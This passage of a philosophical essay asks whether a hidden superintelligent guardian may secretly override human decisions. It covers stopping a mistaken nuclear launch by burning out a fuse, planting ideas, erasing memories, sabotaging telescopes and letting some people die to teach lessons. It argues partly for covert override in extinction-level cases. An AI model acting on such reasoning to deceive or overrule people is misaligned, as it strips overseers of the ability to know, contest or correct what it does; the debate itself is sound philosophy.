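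The cordon also counts against the keeper as evidence of what it intends. Quinn imagined that you are on a train, on your way to save some drowning people, when you see someone tied to the track. You could stop the train, but you let it continue because you need it to reach the people drowning. Quinn thought you would be killing the person on the track, although you did nothing. If you had some other reason for not stopping the train, and wouldn't have minded if somebody else had stopped it, you would only be letting the person die. A keeper that lets a plague run because it wants to study the results is using the plague as you used the train. It would mind if somebody else stopped the plague, and turning back the cure would make this plain. Foot similarly suggested that if we refuse to feed a beggar because researchers need bodies, we are inclined to count this as a breach of the duty not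 to injure, even though we only withheld food.

McMahan, Woollard and Hanser are more lenient about withdrawing a shield than about turning back a cure, but the keeper's hiding complicates this. Woollard notes that if villagers have come to rely on someone's money, he may have to give them notice before he stops paying. We can't prepare for the loss of a shield we have never heard of, and the keeper can't give notice without revealing itself. Reed and Hershenov (2026), in *Interdisciplinary Activities*, object to a paper on pregnancy by Elselijn Kingma and Woollard. They argue that a victim who depends on the agent's help isn't in the same position as Victor, who didn't depend on Bob for anything. That would favour the keeper, unless the keeper made us dependent.

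A keeper might also remove a protection that nobody has discovered. Suppose the only cure for the plague is a rare wild plant, and the keeper destroys it before any botanist finds it. Woollard would treat an unclaimed natural resource that the victim isn't using as though it were the agent's own, so the keeper would merely be allowing harm. That is hard to accept, because our ignorance of a cure shouldn't make destroying it any less wrong. The Notre Dame reviewer raises a related problem with the case of an astronaut who has run out of oxygen in a cave on Mars. The cave contains a pocket of air that only his enemy knows about, and the enemy pumps it out. The enemy clearly does harm, although hardly anybody would expect to find air there.

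### When the guardian helped to cause the plague

The virus may have reached the farmer because of something the guardian did long ago, such as disturbing the bats with a probe or secretly encouraging people to settle near them.

Jason Hanna discusses a woman who put poison in a teapot this morning and could still warn the man who will drink from it this afternoon. If she says nothing, she lets her earlier act become a killing, though she isn't killing him now. Normally someone who can save either one person or five should save the five, but Hanna thinks the woman must warn the one man even if this means leaving five strangers to drown. But if an unconscious person blocks the only road, she may not drive over that person, even to save five people who are about to drink the poison.

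A guardian that started the plague by accident should therefore deal with it before a larger disaster it had no part in. It still must not release the milder virus that would kill ten thousand people. Ingmar Persson thinks special concern for one's own wrongs is self-indulgent, and asks why the guardian should care more about the deaths it caused than about deaths in general. The victims might answer that they have a complaint against this guardian in particular, which victims of other disasters don't have.

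Charlotte Unruh points out that cases like the poisoner's are common once we consider future generations, as with our past carbon emissions. They would be even more common for a guardian that has been active for thousands of years. A guardian that has quietly stopped every small outbreak may have left us with fewer vaccines and hospitals than we would otherwise have built. If it then stands by during a large outbreak, it can't claim to have left us as it found us.

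A keeper that runs a simulated world has the weakest excuse for allowing a plague. It made the bat and the virus, or the rules that produced them, so no plague in that world is natural in the sense that would excuse the keeper.

### The best case for leaving us alone

The case against outside help usually starts with John Stuart Mill's *A Few Words on Non-Intervention* (1859), which argues that foreign powers should generally not help a people overthrow its own rulers. Mill thought that outsiders can rarely be sure even a successful intervention will do the people good, and that a people who haven't cared enough about freedom to fight for it will soon lose it if others give it to them. He made exceptions, including for intervening to stop another country's intervention, and a keeper might defend its cordon on roughly those grounds.

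The essay wasn't a plea for isolation, and The Spectator welcomed it that December as an exposition of the "fallacy of isolation". Mill also limited his rule to nations that were one another's equals, "like Christian Europe". In a passage that the book catalogue Margins quotes, he wrote that those he called barbarians "have no rights as a nation" beyond treatment that would prepare them to become one. He had spent his career at the East India Company, which ruled much of India. A keeper and the people it keeps are about as unequal as two parties could be, so a keeper that followed Mill exactly would be permitted to govern us. Anyone who wants to defend abstention has to use his reasons without his exception for unequal parties.

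Mill's reasons against intervention don't apply well to a natural plague. A people may need to struggle for its freedom to learn how to keep it, but it doesn't need to earn protection from a virus. Mill's doubt about whether intervention does good is also weaker if the guardian predicts well. His argument about struggle keeps some force against a guardian that wants to reform our governments, however accurate its forecasts, but it has none if the alternative to intervention is extinction, because nobody would be left to learn.

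In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer bases non-intervention on a community's right to determine its own affairs, including through internal argument and struggle, but he allows rescue from massacre or enslavement. A guardian's skill at prediction doesn't defeat this right, just as an expert who could foresee which marriages would be happy wouldn't be entitled to choose our spouses. Stopping a plague, however, doesn't override any decision the community has made. If a government were about to wipe out its own people with an engineered virus, Walzer's exception for massacre would apply. Because the right to self-determination belongs to the community, it can't be a reason to let the whole community die.

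The politician Richard Cobden, in *Nonintervention*, took a stricter view, denying that any foreign state may interfere by force, even to confer a benefit, without the other state's consent. A hidden guardian can't obtain consent. It could compare us to an unconscious patient, whom doctors treat on the assumption that he would want to live. That comparison is reasonable if a plague will kill everyone next week, but less reasonable if the guardian has years to spare, because it could reveal itself and ask.

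The remaining argument for abstention is that rescuers make mistakes. Let *p* be the chance that a plague will kill everyone if the guardian does nothing, and *f* the chance that its rescue fails. On the pessimistic assumption that a failed rescue also kills everyone, the guardian should act only if

*f* < *p*.

If *p* is 99%, even a rescue that fails half the time is much better than none. If *p* is 1%, the guardian should stay out unless its rescues succeed more than 99% of the time. The danger is that it will overestimate *p*. Suppose it examines 1,000 viruses, of which one would kill everyone (the numbers are invented). It recognises that one but also raises a false alarm over 1% of the others. About ten alarms are then false for each true one, so an alarm means only a 9% chance of extinction, and a rescue that fails 10% of the time would do more harm than good. If it raised a false alarm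 over only one harmless virus in 100,000, an alarm would be 99% reliable and the same rescue would be worthwhile. The argument from error is therefore strong against a guardian that is easily alarmed and often intervenes, but weak against one that predicts well and waits for a threat of extinction.

Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill raise a problem for any rescuer who accepts the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing. Everything we do will probably harm somebody in the distant future in ways we can't foresee. If the guardian cures the farmer, one of his descendants may start a war. Since doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, the guardian seems safest doing as little as possible. Unruh replies that doing harm is harder to justify only if the act raises somebody's risk at the time. As far as anyone can tell, curing the farmer makes a future war no more likely than letting him die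 would. A guardian that could foresee the war couldn't use this reply. It would have to weigh the war against the plague, although a plague that would kill everyone would easily outweigh the war.

### What we owe wild animals

People already have to decide how much to help far weaker beings, because disease, drought and predators kill wild animals all the time and we mostly allow it.

Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka defend a version of this policy in *Zoopolis* (2011). They argue that humans should treat communities of wild animals as sovereign, which means not taking their land or managing their lives. Humans may still help them, for instance after a natural disaster, if the help leaves them able to live independently. A guardian following this model would let us run our own affairs but could stop the plague.

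Oscar Horta objects in *Zoopolis, Intervention and the State of Nature* (2013) that most wild animals get very little from their sovereignty. Most species have far more young than can survive. A cod may lay several million eggs in a season, but in a stable population only about two of the young a female produces in her lifetime will live to breed. Many of the others starve or are eaten soon after hatching. Horta compares this to a failed state, which can't demand that outsiders stay away while most of its citizens die.

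The comparison fits most of human history, when roughly half of all children died before they grew up. Today about 4% die before the age of five. Horta's objection would therefore have been strong against a guardian watching a medieval village, and is weaker now. A defender of abstention could point out that, as far as anyone knows, people brought about this improvement themselves. But the children who died in the village got nothing from it, and they never agreed to go without help so that later generations could be independent.

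Helping wild animals is harder in one respect, because saving a gazelle may starve a lion, whereas nobody depends on the farmer's virus. People have even stopped plagues among animals. Since the late 1970s, European governments have cleared rabies from much of western Europe by scattering bait containing vaccine for foxes. They did it mainly to protect people and pets, and fox numbers rose afterwards in several places, which presumably harmed the mice that foxes eat. Still, few people think the vaccine wronged the foxes or took away their independence.

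A guardian might think it owes us less because the gap between it and us is as wide as the gap between us and foxes. Woollard allows that a being's nature can make a difference. We may destroy one rare tree to save several others, but we may not harm one person to save several people from the same harm, because a person has authority over her own body. According to the Notre Dame review, Woollard connects this authority with the ability to choose our own ends and pursue them over time. We have that ability however clever the guardian is. Unlike the foxes, we could also understand an explanation of what the guardian was doing.

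## Whether covert guidance is worse than abstention

A guardian that accepts a duty to rescue us still has to choose whether to help secretly or openly. If it helps secretly, it may save our lives, but it also makes a decision for us and leaves us with a false account of what happened.

### One war, three policies

Suppose a faulty satellite reports that a hundred missiles are approaching a country's capital. The president has eleven minutes to respond, believes the report, and is about to order a launch that will start a war and kill two billion people (the numbers are invented). A hidden guardian knows the report is false.

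If the guardian abstains, two billion people die. It has told nobody anything false and has left the decision to people, though in practice one frightened president with a broken satellite makes that decision.

A hidden protector that guides events covertly might, for example, burn out a fuse so that a launch order never reaches the missiles. Everyone would then believe that a lucky fault had prevented the war.

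To help openly, the guardian could phone the president, say what it is, and show him that the sky is empty. He would still decide for himself, but he might take the call for an enemy trick. The guardian could instead disable the missiles and announce it. That would work even if he didn't trust the guardian, but the guardian would then be making the decision for him.

| Policy | Who suffers? | Whom does the guardian deceive? | Who decides? |
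|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention | About two billion people | Nobody, unless it has disguised itself | The president, misled by a satellite |
| Covert guidance | Nobody, in the short run | The president and everyone who later studies the crisis | The guardian |
| Open warning | Nobody, if the president believes it | Nobody | The president |
| Open disarmament | Nobody, in the short run | Nobody | The guardian |

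An honest warning would be best if it worked, so anyone who defends covert guidance has to show that it is better than a warning, not just better than letting the war happen.

### Tegmark's protector god

Tegmark (2017), in *Life 3.0*, describes a "protector god", an AI that knows almost everything and can do almost anything. It makes people as happy as it can, but only through interventions that preserve their feeling of being in control, and it hides so well that many people doubt it exists. Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, lists it among the book's twelve possible futures, along with a "zookeeper" AI. The zookeeper differs from Ball's keepers because its humans feel like zoo animals and lament their fate.

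Tegmark imagines that the protector god begins as an AI called Prometheus, whose builders give it control. Prometheus then hides itself and erases people's knowledge that it exists. This would keep its builders from revealing it, but only by altering their memories.

Tegmark's hidden machine improves our lives through small nudges. He suggests that in the 1930s it could have worked out what Hitler was planning and given him a fatal stroke. It could also prevent an accidental nuclear war in a way we would dismiss as luck, and give people ideas for useful inventions while they sleep.

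Tegmark contrasts the protector god with a "benevolent dictator", an AI that rules openly. The dictator ends poverty and disease, but everybody wears a device that can watch, punish, sedate or execute them. Many people find their lives pleasant but meaningless, since there is no real point in doing research that the AI has already done. The protector god hides so that people can keep their sense of purpose.

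Tegmark gives three drawbacks of a hidden protector AI. First, some religious people may object that the AI is trying to outdo their god, or is interfering with a divine plan in which people do good by their own choice. Second, the AI must allow some preventable suffering, because too many lucky escapes would reveal it. Tegmark compares this to the film *The Imitation Game*, in which British codebreakers know about German submarine attacks but act on only a fraction of them to protect their secret. Third, people get much simpler technology than the AI could give them, because they must seem to invent it themselves. The AI may even slow their progress so that they can't detect it.

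A guardian that stays hidden might have to allow considerable suffering. Suppose people know that one crisis in five normally ends in disaster. To make its record look exactly like chance, the guardian would have to let one crisis in five go wrong, so it would not reduce the number of disasters on average. It could do better only if people were unsure of the normal rate, or if it stopped large disasters and let small ones happen.

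Tegmark explains that the protector god AI allows suffering because people are happier overall if they feel free. But people can feel free without being in control, just as a toddler with a toy steering wheel in the back seat can feel that she is driving. If what matters is directing our own lives, and not just feeling that we do, the protector god gives us much less than it seems to.

### Going around people's reasons

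Critics usually object that covert guidance manipulates people, but philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. Some define it as influence that bypasses a person's reason, and others as influence that is hidden. An idea planted in a sleeping inventor's head fits both definitions. But *Interpersonal Manipulation* notes that both kinds of definition face counterexamples. The guardian could manipulate the defence minister by leaking a genuine document to her, timed so that she will argue against a launch, even if she reasons perfectly well about it. Influence can also be manipulative without being hidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists constant nagging and threats to sulk among manipulative tactics.

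The most influential account treats manipulation as a kind of trickery, in which the manipulator tries to make someone believe, want or feel something in a way the manipulator itself regards as faulty. By this test, the guardian can draw the president's attention to the ground radar, which shows no missiles, without tricking him. But it does trick him if it fills him with dread it knows is groundless, or makes him doubt his own sound judgement so that he will follow a particular adviser. *Interpersonal Manipulation* argues that this account fails too, so the definition remains unsettled. Still, planting fears in the president's mind is manipulation on any plausible definition, while burning out a fuse hardly counts, because it changes what he can do rather than how he thinks.

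The burnt fuse still leaves people with a false history, even if it doesn't corrupt science as Ball feared. Engineers will report the fault, and a parliament that later votes on whether to keep the missiles will rely on their report.

### From a nudged asteroid to a false sky

Some secret interventions are much easier to defend than others. Deflecting an asteroid doesn't overrule anyone's decision, because no one chose to be hit. If astronomers hadn't found the asteroid yet, deflecting it doesn't mislead them about its path. People remain unaware that they have a guardian, as they were before.

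Disabling a weapon overrules whoever ordered its use. In the false alarm case this is a minor wrong, if it is one at all, because the president wants to answer an attack, not start a war by mistake. If he were launching an unprovoked attack, the guardian would be defeating his real aim, but we don't usually think a bystander wrongs a gunman by jamming his gun. The deception is a side effect, since the fuse really did burn out and people are mistaken only about why.

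Planting an idea in someone's mind is worse than abstaining because the person can't ask where the idea came from. In September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of American missiles was false, and many people credit him with preventing a war. If a guardian had put that judgement in his head, they would be crediting him with the guardian's decision. A guardian that respected his judgement could have sent him genuine readings from another satellite to compare with the warning.

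Manufacturing evidence misleads more people, and for longer. If the guardian prevents the war by forging a message in which the other country's leader offers peace talks, both governments may act on it for years. When the leaders meet, one will thank the other for a message he never sent, and the guardian will need a second forgery to explain the first. During the Second World War, the British sometimes sent aircraft to "discover" enemy convoys that their codebreakers had already located, so that the enemy would blame the aircraft. The guardian would be using this kind of deception on the people it protects rather than on an enemy.

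Silence becomes a lie when the guardian acts to make people believe something false. A guardian that ignores our messages is only being silent. One that burns out the fuse and leaves the engineers to draw their own conclusions comes close to lying, and it does lie if it also scorches the nearby wires to make the fault look old. By the same test, a guardian that never intervenes still lies if it disguises its probes as rocks.

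The planetarium is the extreme case, because its keeper fabricates the whole sky. It might never influence a war or an election, yet it would deceive everyone about almost everything beyond the Earth. A guardian can therefore deceive us a great deal while having little influence on what we do.

### The case for a secret rescue

The best argument for covert guidance is that people must be alive to direct their own lives. By burning out the fuse, the guardian takes one decision away from the president and lets two billion people go on making their own. They have a false belief about the fuse, but it won't affect most of their choices.

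A secret rescue may also leave people freer than open rule would. Under Tegmark's benevolent dictator, people who want more say in their society keep quiet because challenging the machine would be suicidal. People who don't know about the fuse can still argue, vote and replace their governments.

But a guardian can help people openly without ruling them, so a defender of secrecy has to explain why it couldn't tell them the truth. Eleven minutes may be too short for the guardian to introduce itself convincingly. That would justify burning out the fuse secretly, but the guardian could still explain itself the next day.

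A better reason for lasting secrecy is that people might obey a guardian they knew about, even if it never gave orders. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, expects that we would work to please a friendly superintelligence, as dogs and cats work to please us so that we will feed them. If he is right, a guardian that revealed itself could end up ruling us without intending to. But the guardian might be wrong in predicting how people would react.

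The argument supports only limited intervention. A guardian that stopped one war would leave people in charge of nearly everything else. If it also prevented every riot, recession and unhappy marriage, people would direct very little themselves, even if each intervention did some good.

The guardian also needs limits on its methods, because even the least interference necessary for its goal can include doing things to people's minds that few of them would accept. Tegmark describes another AI, the "gatekeeper", whose only goal is to stop anyone from building a second superintelligence while interfering as little as necessary. It might begin by spreading the idea that humans should stay in charge. If that failed, it could discourage researchers, sabotage their work, and finally erase their memories.

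### Power that is never used

Someone who distrusts covert guidance might prefer a guardian that only watches, but on the political philosopher Philip Pettit's account, that guardian would also make us less free. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) draws on the Roman idea that a slave is unfree even under a kind master, because the slave can act only while the master allows it.

According to Pettit, one agent interferes with another's choice by removing an option, replacing it with a different one (for example by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening any of these. An agent dominates someone in a choice if it has the power to interfere more or less at will, even if it never does. In Pettit's example, an employer could fire a worker for speaking out about the government but lets the worker speak. The worker has permission to speak, which Pettit thinks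 falls short of freedom.

He considers domination clearly objectionable when it extends to people's basic liberties, such as speaking, moving house and managing their own affairs. A guardian that can stop missiles and rewrite memories can interfere with all of these, so it dominates us whether it abstains, guides us or helps us openly. Covert guidance adds actual interference, because burning out the fuse removes an option and planting a false idea misrepresents one.

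A guardian can dominate people even if it stays hidden. Pettit holds that people can be dominated without knowing it. If they later learn that somebody dominated them, they will recognise that they were not fully free at the time. The dominating agent does have to know about its power over them, and a guardian would meet that condition.

On this view, the remedy is to put the power under control, and doing nothing does not achieve that. Sparrow applies Pettit's theory to AI and concludes that a friendly superintelligence would still be our master. He argues that the ultimate check on a government is its citizens' ability to overthrow it, and doubts that we could overthrow a superintelligence. A hidden guardian is even harder to check, because people cannot contest decisions they don't know about.

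A guardian with narrower abilities would dominate us less. Pettit discusses lifesavers on a beach who follow a few fixed plans for rescuing swimmers. He thinks they would dominate people there if, for instance, they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim. A machine that could only disable missiles would be unable to interfere with most of our basic liberties.

### Does unused power wrong anyone?

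The main reply to Pettit is that a power wrongs nobody until someone uses it. *Non-domination and pure negative liberty* (2012) reports that Matthew Kramer and Ian Carter question whether we need the idea of domination, since a "pure negative" view of liberty, which defines freedom as the absence of interference, may explain the same harms. On this view, if an employer has a one in ten chance of firing a worker who speaks out, that risk is enough to explain why the worker is less free. The worker loses no freedom if the employer would certainly never do it.

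Pettit answers that we have two reasons to worry about somebody's power over us. They might use it, and they have it at all, which remains a concern however unlikely they are to use it. He applies this only to power that already exists. A machine that is already able to control us dominates us, but the possibility that somebody may one day build one does not.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers still dispute whether domination requires the use of power. Pettit's view is more convincing for the employer than for a hidden guardian. Workers who know that their boss can fire them watch what they say, but nobody changes their behaviour because of a guardian they have never heard of. The main remaining concern is the risk that the guardian will change its mind, which the pure negative view can also count. If an abstaining guardian has a one in 100,000 chance each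 year of abandoning its rule, as in the earlier example, the chance that it does so during any one 70-year life is only 0.07%, which a person could reasonably ignore. But it will probably do so within 100,000 years, so humanity as a whole could not reasonably ignore the risk.

The guardian may not have wronged anyone simply by being powerful, since it may never have chosen to be. But it chooses to stay hidden, which prevents anyone from limiting that power.

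Luck (2024) replies differently in *Freedom, AI and God*. He accepts that a friendly superintelligence would reduce our freedom but doubts that this would be so bad. He imagines that people become decadent and fearful and decide to attack alien civilisations that might threaten their luxury. If their AI can never act against their interests, they destroy or dominate all other sentient life. If it can, it stops them, which Luck thinks is clearly the better future. He concludes that we should want as much freedom as we can have while something is still able to stop us for the right reasons, and suggests that we shouldn't wish away a benevolent alien civilisation with the same ability.

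His example is a good reason to want a guardian who can prevent an atrocity, but it doesn't give the guardian a reason to hide. The people in his story built their AI and know it exists, so they can at least argue with it about which reasons are right. Only a hidden guardian would judge its own reasons without hearing any objections.

### What each theory says about the choice

The table applies these views to the false alarm. It includes the philosopher Niko Kolodny's view, as Pettit describes it, that the deeper evil is subordination. On this view, subordination requires people to register another's greater power, for instance by submitting to it, and arises only between individual, natural persons.

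| View | Abstention compared with covert guidance | Open help |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to rescue | Abstention is worse, because two billion people die | As good as covert guidance if it saves as many |
| Objection to manipulation | Planting a fear is objectionable; burning out a fuse hardly is | An honest warning is fine |
| Objection to deception | Covert guidance is worse, unless the abstaining guardian also disguises itself | Best |
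| Freedom as absence of interference | The fuse removes the president's option, but the war would remove far more people's | A warning interferes with nobody |
| Pettit's non-domination | The guardian dominates us either way; covert guidance adds interference | Still domination, unless people can check the guardian |
| Kolodny's non-subordination | No difference, because nobody knows about the guardian | Possible subordination, but not by a machine or a whole civilisation |

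Burning out the fuse is better than letting the war happen, because overruling one order and telling a false story do far less harm than two billion deaths. Burning it out and then telling people would be better still, unless Sparrow's prediction gives the guardian good reason to stay hidden.

The answer changes when less is at stake. Suppose a parliament is about to pass a harmful tax, and the guardian could prevent it by forging a letter that discredits the finance minister. The tax will make people poorer, but they will survive and can repeal it, so the guardian should leave them alone.

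## Whether concealment defeats its own purpose

Even if a guardian is right to stop one war in secret, acting in secret for a long time could defeat the purpose of the secrecy. It might force the guardian to steer people it meant to leave free, lead them to believe they are safer than they are, or leave the guardian with no fair way to stop.

### When the telescopes improve

Suppose a keeper's listening post in the outer solar system gives off a little heat. A telescope 100 times as sensitive as today's could detect the same glow ten times as far away. If people build one, the keeper can move the post ten times as far out, cut its heat to a hundredth, sabotage the telescope, or let people find the post. The keeper will face the same choice with every better instrument and when people send ships to look.

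A keeper that only watches can retreat, but a guardian that goes far must give up some of its rescues. In the false missile alarm, it would have had eleven minutes to learn of the report and stop the launch. Signals travel no faster than light, so it would have needed a machine within 5.5 light minutes of the Earth, or about 100 million kilometres, which is closer than the Sun. An asteroid thirty years from impact leaves much more time. A guardian that only shields us can therefore keep backing away for longer than one that manages our crises.

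Sabotage gets harder as science grows. Suppose, for illustration, that people start ten projects a year that would each expose the keeper if they worked. Over a century, the keeper would have to spoil 1,000 of them. Even if people had only a one in 1,000 chance of noticing each act of sabotage, the keeper would have only a 37% chance of going unnoticed. Astronomers might also wonder why one kind of search always fails.

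A keeper that stays hidden by deciding which sciences people may pursue is no longer abstaining from interference. It acts much like the planners in *The End of Eternity*, who kept removing spaceflight from history. The keeper of a planetarium would have the same reason to hold people back, since Baxter concluded that no simulator could fool a connected culture 100 light years across.

A keeper far more advanced than us might hide better each time we looked harder. Ball assumed it could, and nobody can show he was wrong. But a keeper can hide only what it still controls, which doesn't include light that left its home long ago or the drifting debris that Crawford wants to look for.

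A better reply is that the keeper may want us to find it. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu mention versions of the zoo hypothesis in which the silence ends once we discover how to travel at the speed of light, or once we start a conversation with an intelligent probe nearby. If contact with a probe ends the silence, we get there by searching, so the keeper has no reason to interfere with our telescopes.

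Whether this reply works depends on whether the keeper's reason for hiding ends before we can find it. If it does, the keeper never has to obstruct anyone. But suppose we could find it in 2100, and it believes the news would wreck our society at any time before 2300. It then has to sabotage us for two centuries or accept early discovery. A keeper that hides to save us from becoming permanent pupils is in a worse position, because its reason lasts until we catch up with it, which may never happen.

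Discovery also carries a risk that an announcement wouldn't. If one country's space agency found the probe, its government might keep the find secret and gain an enormous advantage over other countries. A keeper that plans to be discovered should therefore leave something that many observatories can see at once.

### What people learn from a lucky escape

People who survive because of unseen help will naturally credit their own precautions. They can make this mistake even if they reason perfectly well. Someone who starts with no opinion about a yearly risk, and then sees *n* years pass without a disaster, can estimate the risk for the next year with a standard formula known as Laplace's rule:

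1 / (*n* + 2).

Suppose the true chance of an accidental nuclear war is 5% a year (an invented figure) and a hidden guardian prevents every one. After 50 peaceful years, people using Laplace's rule of succession would estimate the annual risk at about 1.9%. After 200 years they would estimate it at 0.5%, a tenth of the real danger. The longer the guardian succeeds, the more people underestimate the danger. If they then cut safety checks to save money, the real danger rises, but the record stays perfect and the guardian has to intervene more often.

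Experiments suggest that people also feel safer after escapes they know were lucky. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) studied near misses, events in which chance helped prevent a failure. In their first study, students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions ended in a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, but their ratings after a failure were significantly different.

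The next studies tested how people act on such information. In one experiment, both groups received data about failures, but only one read a final paragraph about near misses. Across these studies, people who knew about near misses chose the riskier option more readily. They felt less at risk, though they hadn't necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure, so correcting that estimate might not have made them more careful.

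Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, found a similar effect with natural disasters. In a press release on Newswise, the Society for Risk Analysis reports that participants who had experienced a near miss bought less flood insurance than the others, and sometimes none. They were also less willing to evacuate when a hurricane threatened. Experts in risk analysis and natural disasters behaved like the general public.

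These experiments mostly used imaginary situations, and the evidence from real storms is less clear. Dillon's *Close encounters* cites Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter's study of two hurricanes in 1996. Some people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which hit North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached, that unnecessary trip played only a minor part in their decisions. Dow and Cutter were testing whether a false alarm makes people distrust warnings, which is a slightly different question, so their result doesn't refute the experiments. But it suggests that one lucky escape may matter less when a real storm is on the way.

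Organisations can also come to treat lucky escapes as normal. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014) reports that foam had struck the space shuttle on at least seven launches before the loss of *Columbia* in 2003. It also describes research by Peter Madsen, a business professor, on two decades of uncrewed NASA flights, which found that NASA was more likely to report near misses when it put safety ahead of other goals. A careful organisation can therefore learn from near misses if it knows they happened.

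A hidden guardian can deprive people of the knowledge they would gain from a near miss. NASA's engineers could in principle examine the damage from a foam strike, but if the guardian moves an asteroid before anyone has catalogued it, people have nothing to examine. As far as they know, there was no near miss, so they have no reason to build an asteroid survey.

### Frightening people, or letting some of them die

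The guardian could try to choose rescues that scare people. Dillon distinguishes "resilient" near misses, which seem to show that the system held, from "vulnerable" ones, which people see as disasters that almost happened. In an experiment about a hurricane threat, reported in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015), participants who heard about an earlier near miss that did no harm were less likely to protect themselves than those who heard about no near miss, or about one with obvious bad consequences. They felt more optimistic, but their general appetite for risk was no different.

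On this evidence, the guardian in the false-alarm case should let the president give his order and then burn out the fuse, instead of quietly correcting the satellite beforehand. Nobody dies, and people learn how close they came to war, although they are wrong about what saved them. But the fright may fade, and some officials will see the blown fuse as proof that the system is safe.

Letting small failures happen may teach a stronger lesson. PreventionWeb reports on a study of about a million insurance policies in Florida between 2002 and 2008. The larger the catastrophic loss, the lower the deductible that homeowners chose when they renewed. (The deductible is the part of a loss that the owner pays, so they were buying more protection.)

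The cost is that people die whom the guardian could have saved. Suppose it allows one accident every ten years, each of which kills 1,000 people, or 10,000 people in a century. The lessons save lives only if the guardian is absent when a larger disaster comes. Say there is a 1% chance that it disappears during the century, and that without it a war killing two billion people would have a 50% chance of happening, or 40% if people had learned from the accidents (all these numbers are invented). The accidents then save an average of

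0.01 × 0.10 × 2,000,000,000 = 2 million lives.

By numbers alone, that is a good trade unless the chance of the guardian disappearing is below one in 20,000. But if the guardian is certain to stay, the 10,000 deaths only give everyone else a more accurate idea of a danger that will never reach them. Letting small failures happen therefore makes the most sense for a guardian that may fail or intends to leave.

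Counting lives also leaves out the guardian's reason for letting these people die, which is to teach the survivors something. By Quinn's test, it is using them. And some dangers have no small version to learn from. Engineers can learn about reactors from a minor leak, but a limited nuclear war might escalate.

### Choosing when to tell

A keeper that hides until we mature has to decide what maturity is. De Magalhães describes the usual idea that we must reach some technological, intellectual or social milestone, but we don't know which. He also thinks an advanced species might think our present values make us unfit for any conversation. We regard even fairly recent human societies as primitive, and our descendants will probably think the same of us. If the keeper's standards rise with ours, no generation will ever meet them. He adds that our short lives might count against us, since a slow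 interstellar conversation could outlast everyone who started it.

People who don't know about the test can't prepare for it, refuse it or appeal against the result. Secrecy may stop them from behaving well only to pass, but it also means that nobody can tell the keeper it is testing the wrong thing. If the keeper looks for starships, it may never invite a peaceful society that prefers to stay at home, but will invite an aggressive one that can build them.

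Waiting may also make the eventual announcement more damaging. When the keeper appears, bereaved families will want to know which deaths it could have prevented. If it has been guiding events, each secret intervention also adds an error to the historical record, and people will have to work out which successes were their own.

But the damage needn't grow every year. People would probably be angrier about a plague the keeper ignored last year than about one it ignored in 1348, and a society that has long expected to find other civilisations might take the news calmly. A keeper that has only watched has no false rescues to confess. The worry is strongest for a keeper that has intervened often and recently.

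If the damage grows, a keeper can postpone the announcement year after year without ever deciding to hide forever. Suppose telling us today would do 100 units of harm, and each year of delay would add one more (the numbers are again invented). A keeper that cares about future harm as much as present harm should tell us now, unless another year of hiding does enough good to make up for the extra unit. But a keeper that gives harm a year away 2% less weight counts next year's 101 units as about 99, which is less than 100, so it waits. A year later it compares 101 with about 100, and waits again.

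A fixed date would prevent this. The keeper could resolve to announce itself 300 years after our first radio broadcast, whatever it thought of us by then. But the date might arrive in the middle of a war, and the keeper could still change it unless it left the announcement to a machine that it couldn't call back.

An observable trigger, such as the first probe we find or our first request for contact, would respond better to events. De Magalhães reports a suggestion that simply issuing an invitation may be the milestone. Such a trigger lets people end the secret through their own actions, but they don't know they are making that choice, and one country could make it for everyone.

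The keeper also chooses the condition for revealing itself, and some conditions would never be met. If Einstein was right that nothing with mass can reach the speed of light, a keeper that waits for us to travel that fast will stay hidden forever.

### Which kinds of hiding survive

None of these arguments shows that every kind of concealment defeats its own purpose. To show that, an argument would have to apply even to a secret that lasts one day, whatever the keeper's motive.

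| Argument | What it defeats | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding forces steering | Permanent hiding that depends on non-interference, if we can eventually find the keeper | Hiding that ends in time, or a keeper willing to obstruct us |
| Secret rescue teaches false lessons | Repeated secret rescue meant to make people able to protect themselves | Abstention, or a guardian that wants only to keep people alive and will never leave |
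| There is no neutral way to end it | The claim that hiding leaves our future entirely to us | Hiding for the keeper's own benefit; a fixed date or trigger weakens the argument but doesn't remove it |

A keeper that hides out of fear avoids all three, because it never promised to respect our choices and loses nothing by wrecking our telescopes. A keeper that hides to study us is more vulnerable to them, because sabotaging us would spoil the record it was hiding to protect. It should therefore plan to finish its study before we can find it.

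Concealment for the sake of our autonomy is the hardest to defend because, even if the keeper hides only briefly, it decides without us whether we may know about it. A short secret is still easier to justify than a long one. If the guardian that burned out the fuse admits it the next day, nobody will have had time to rewrite the safety rules in the mistaken belief that the fuse failed by chance.
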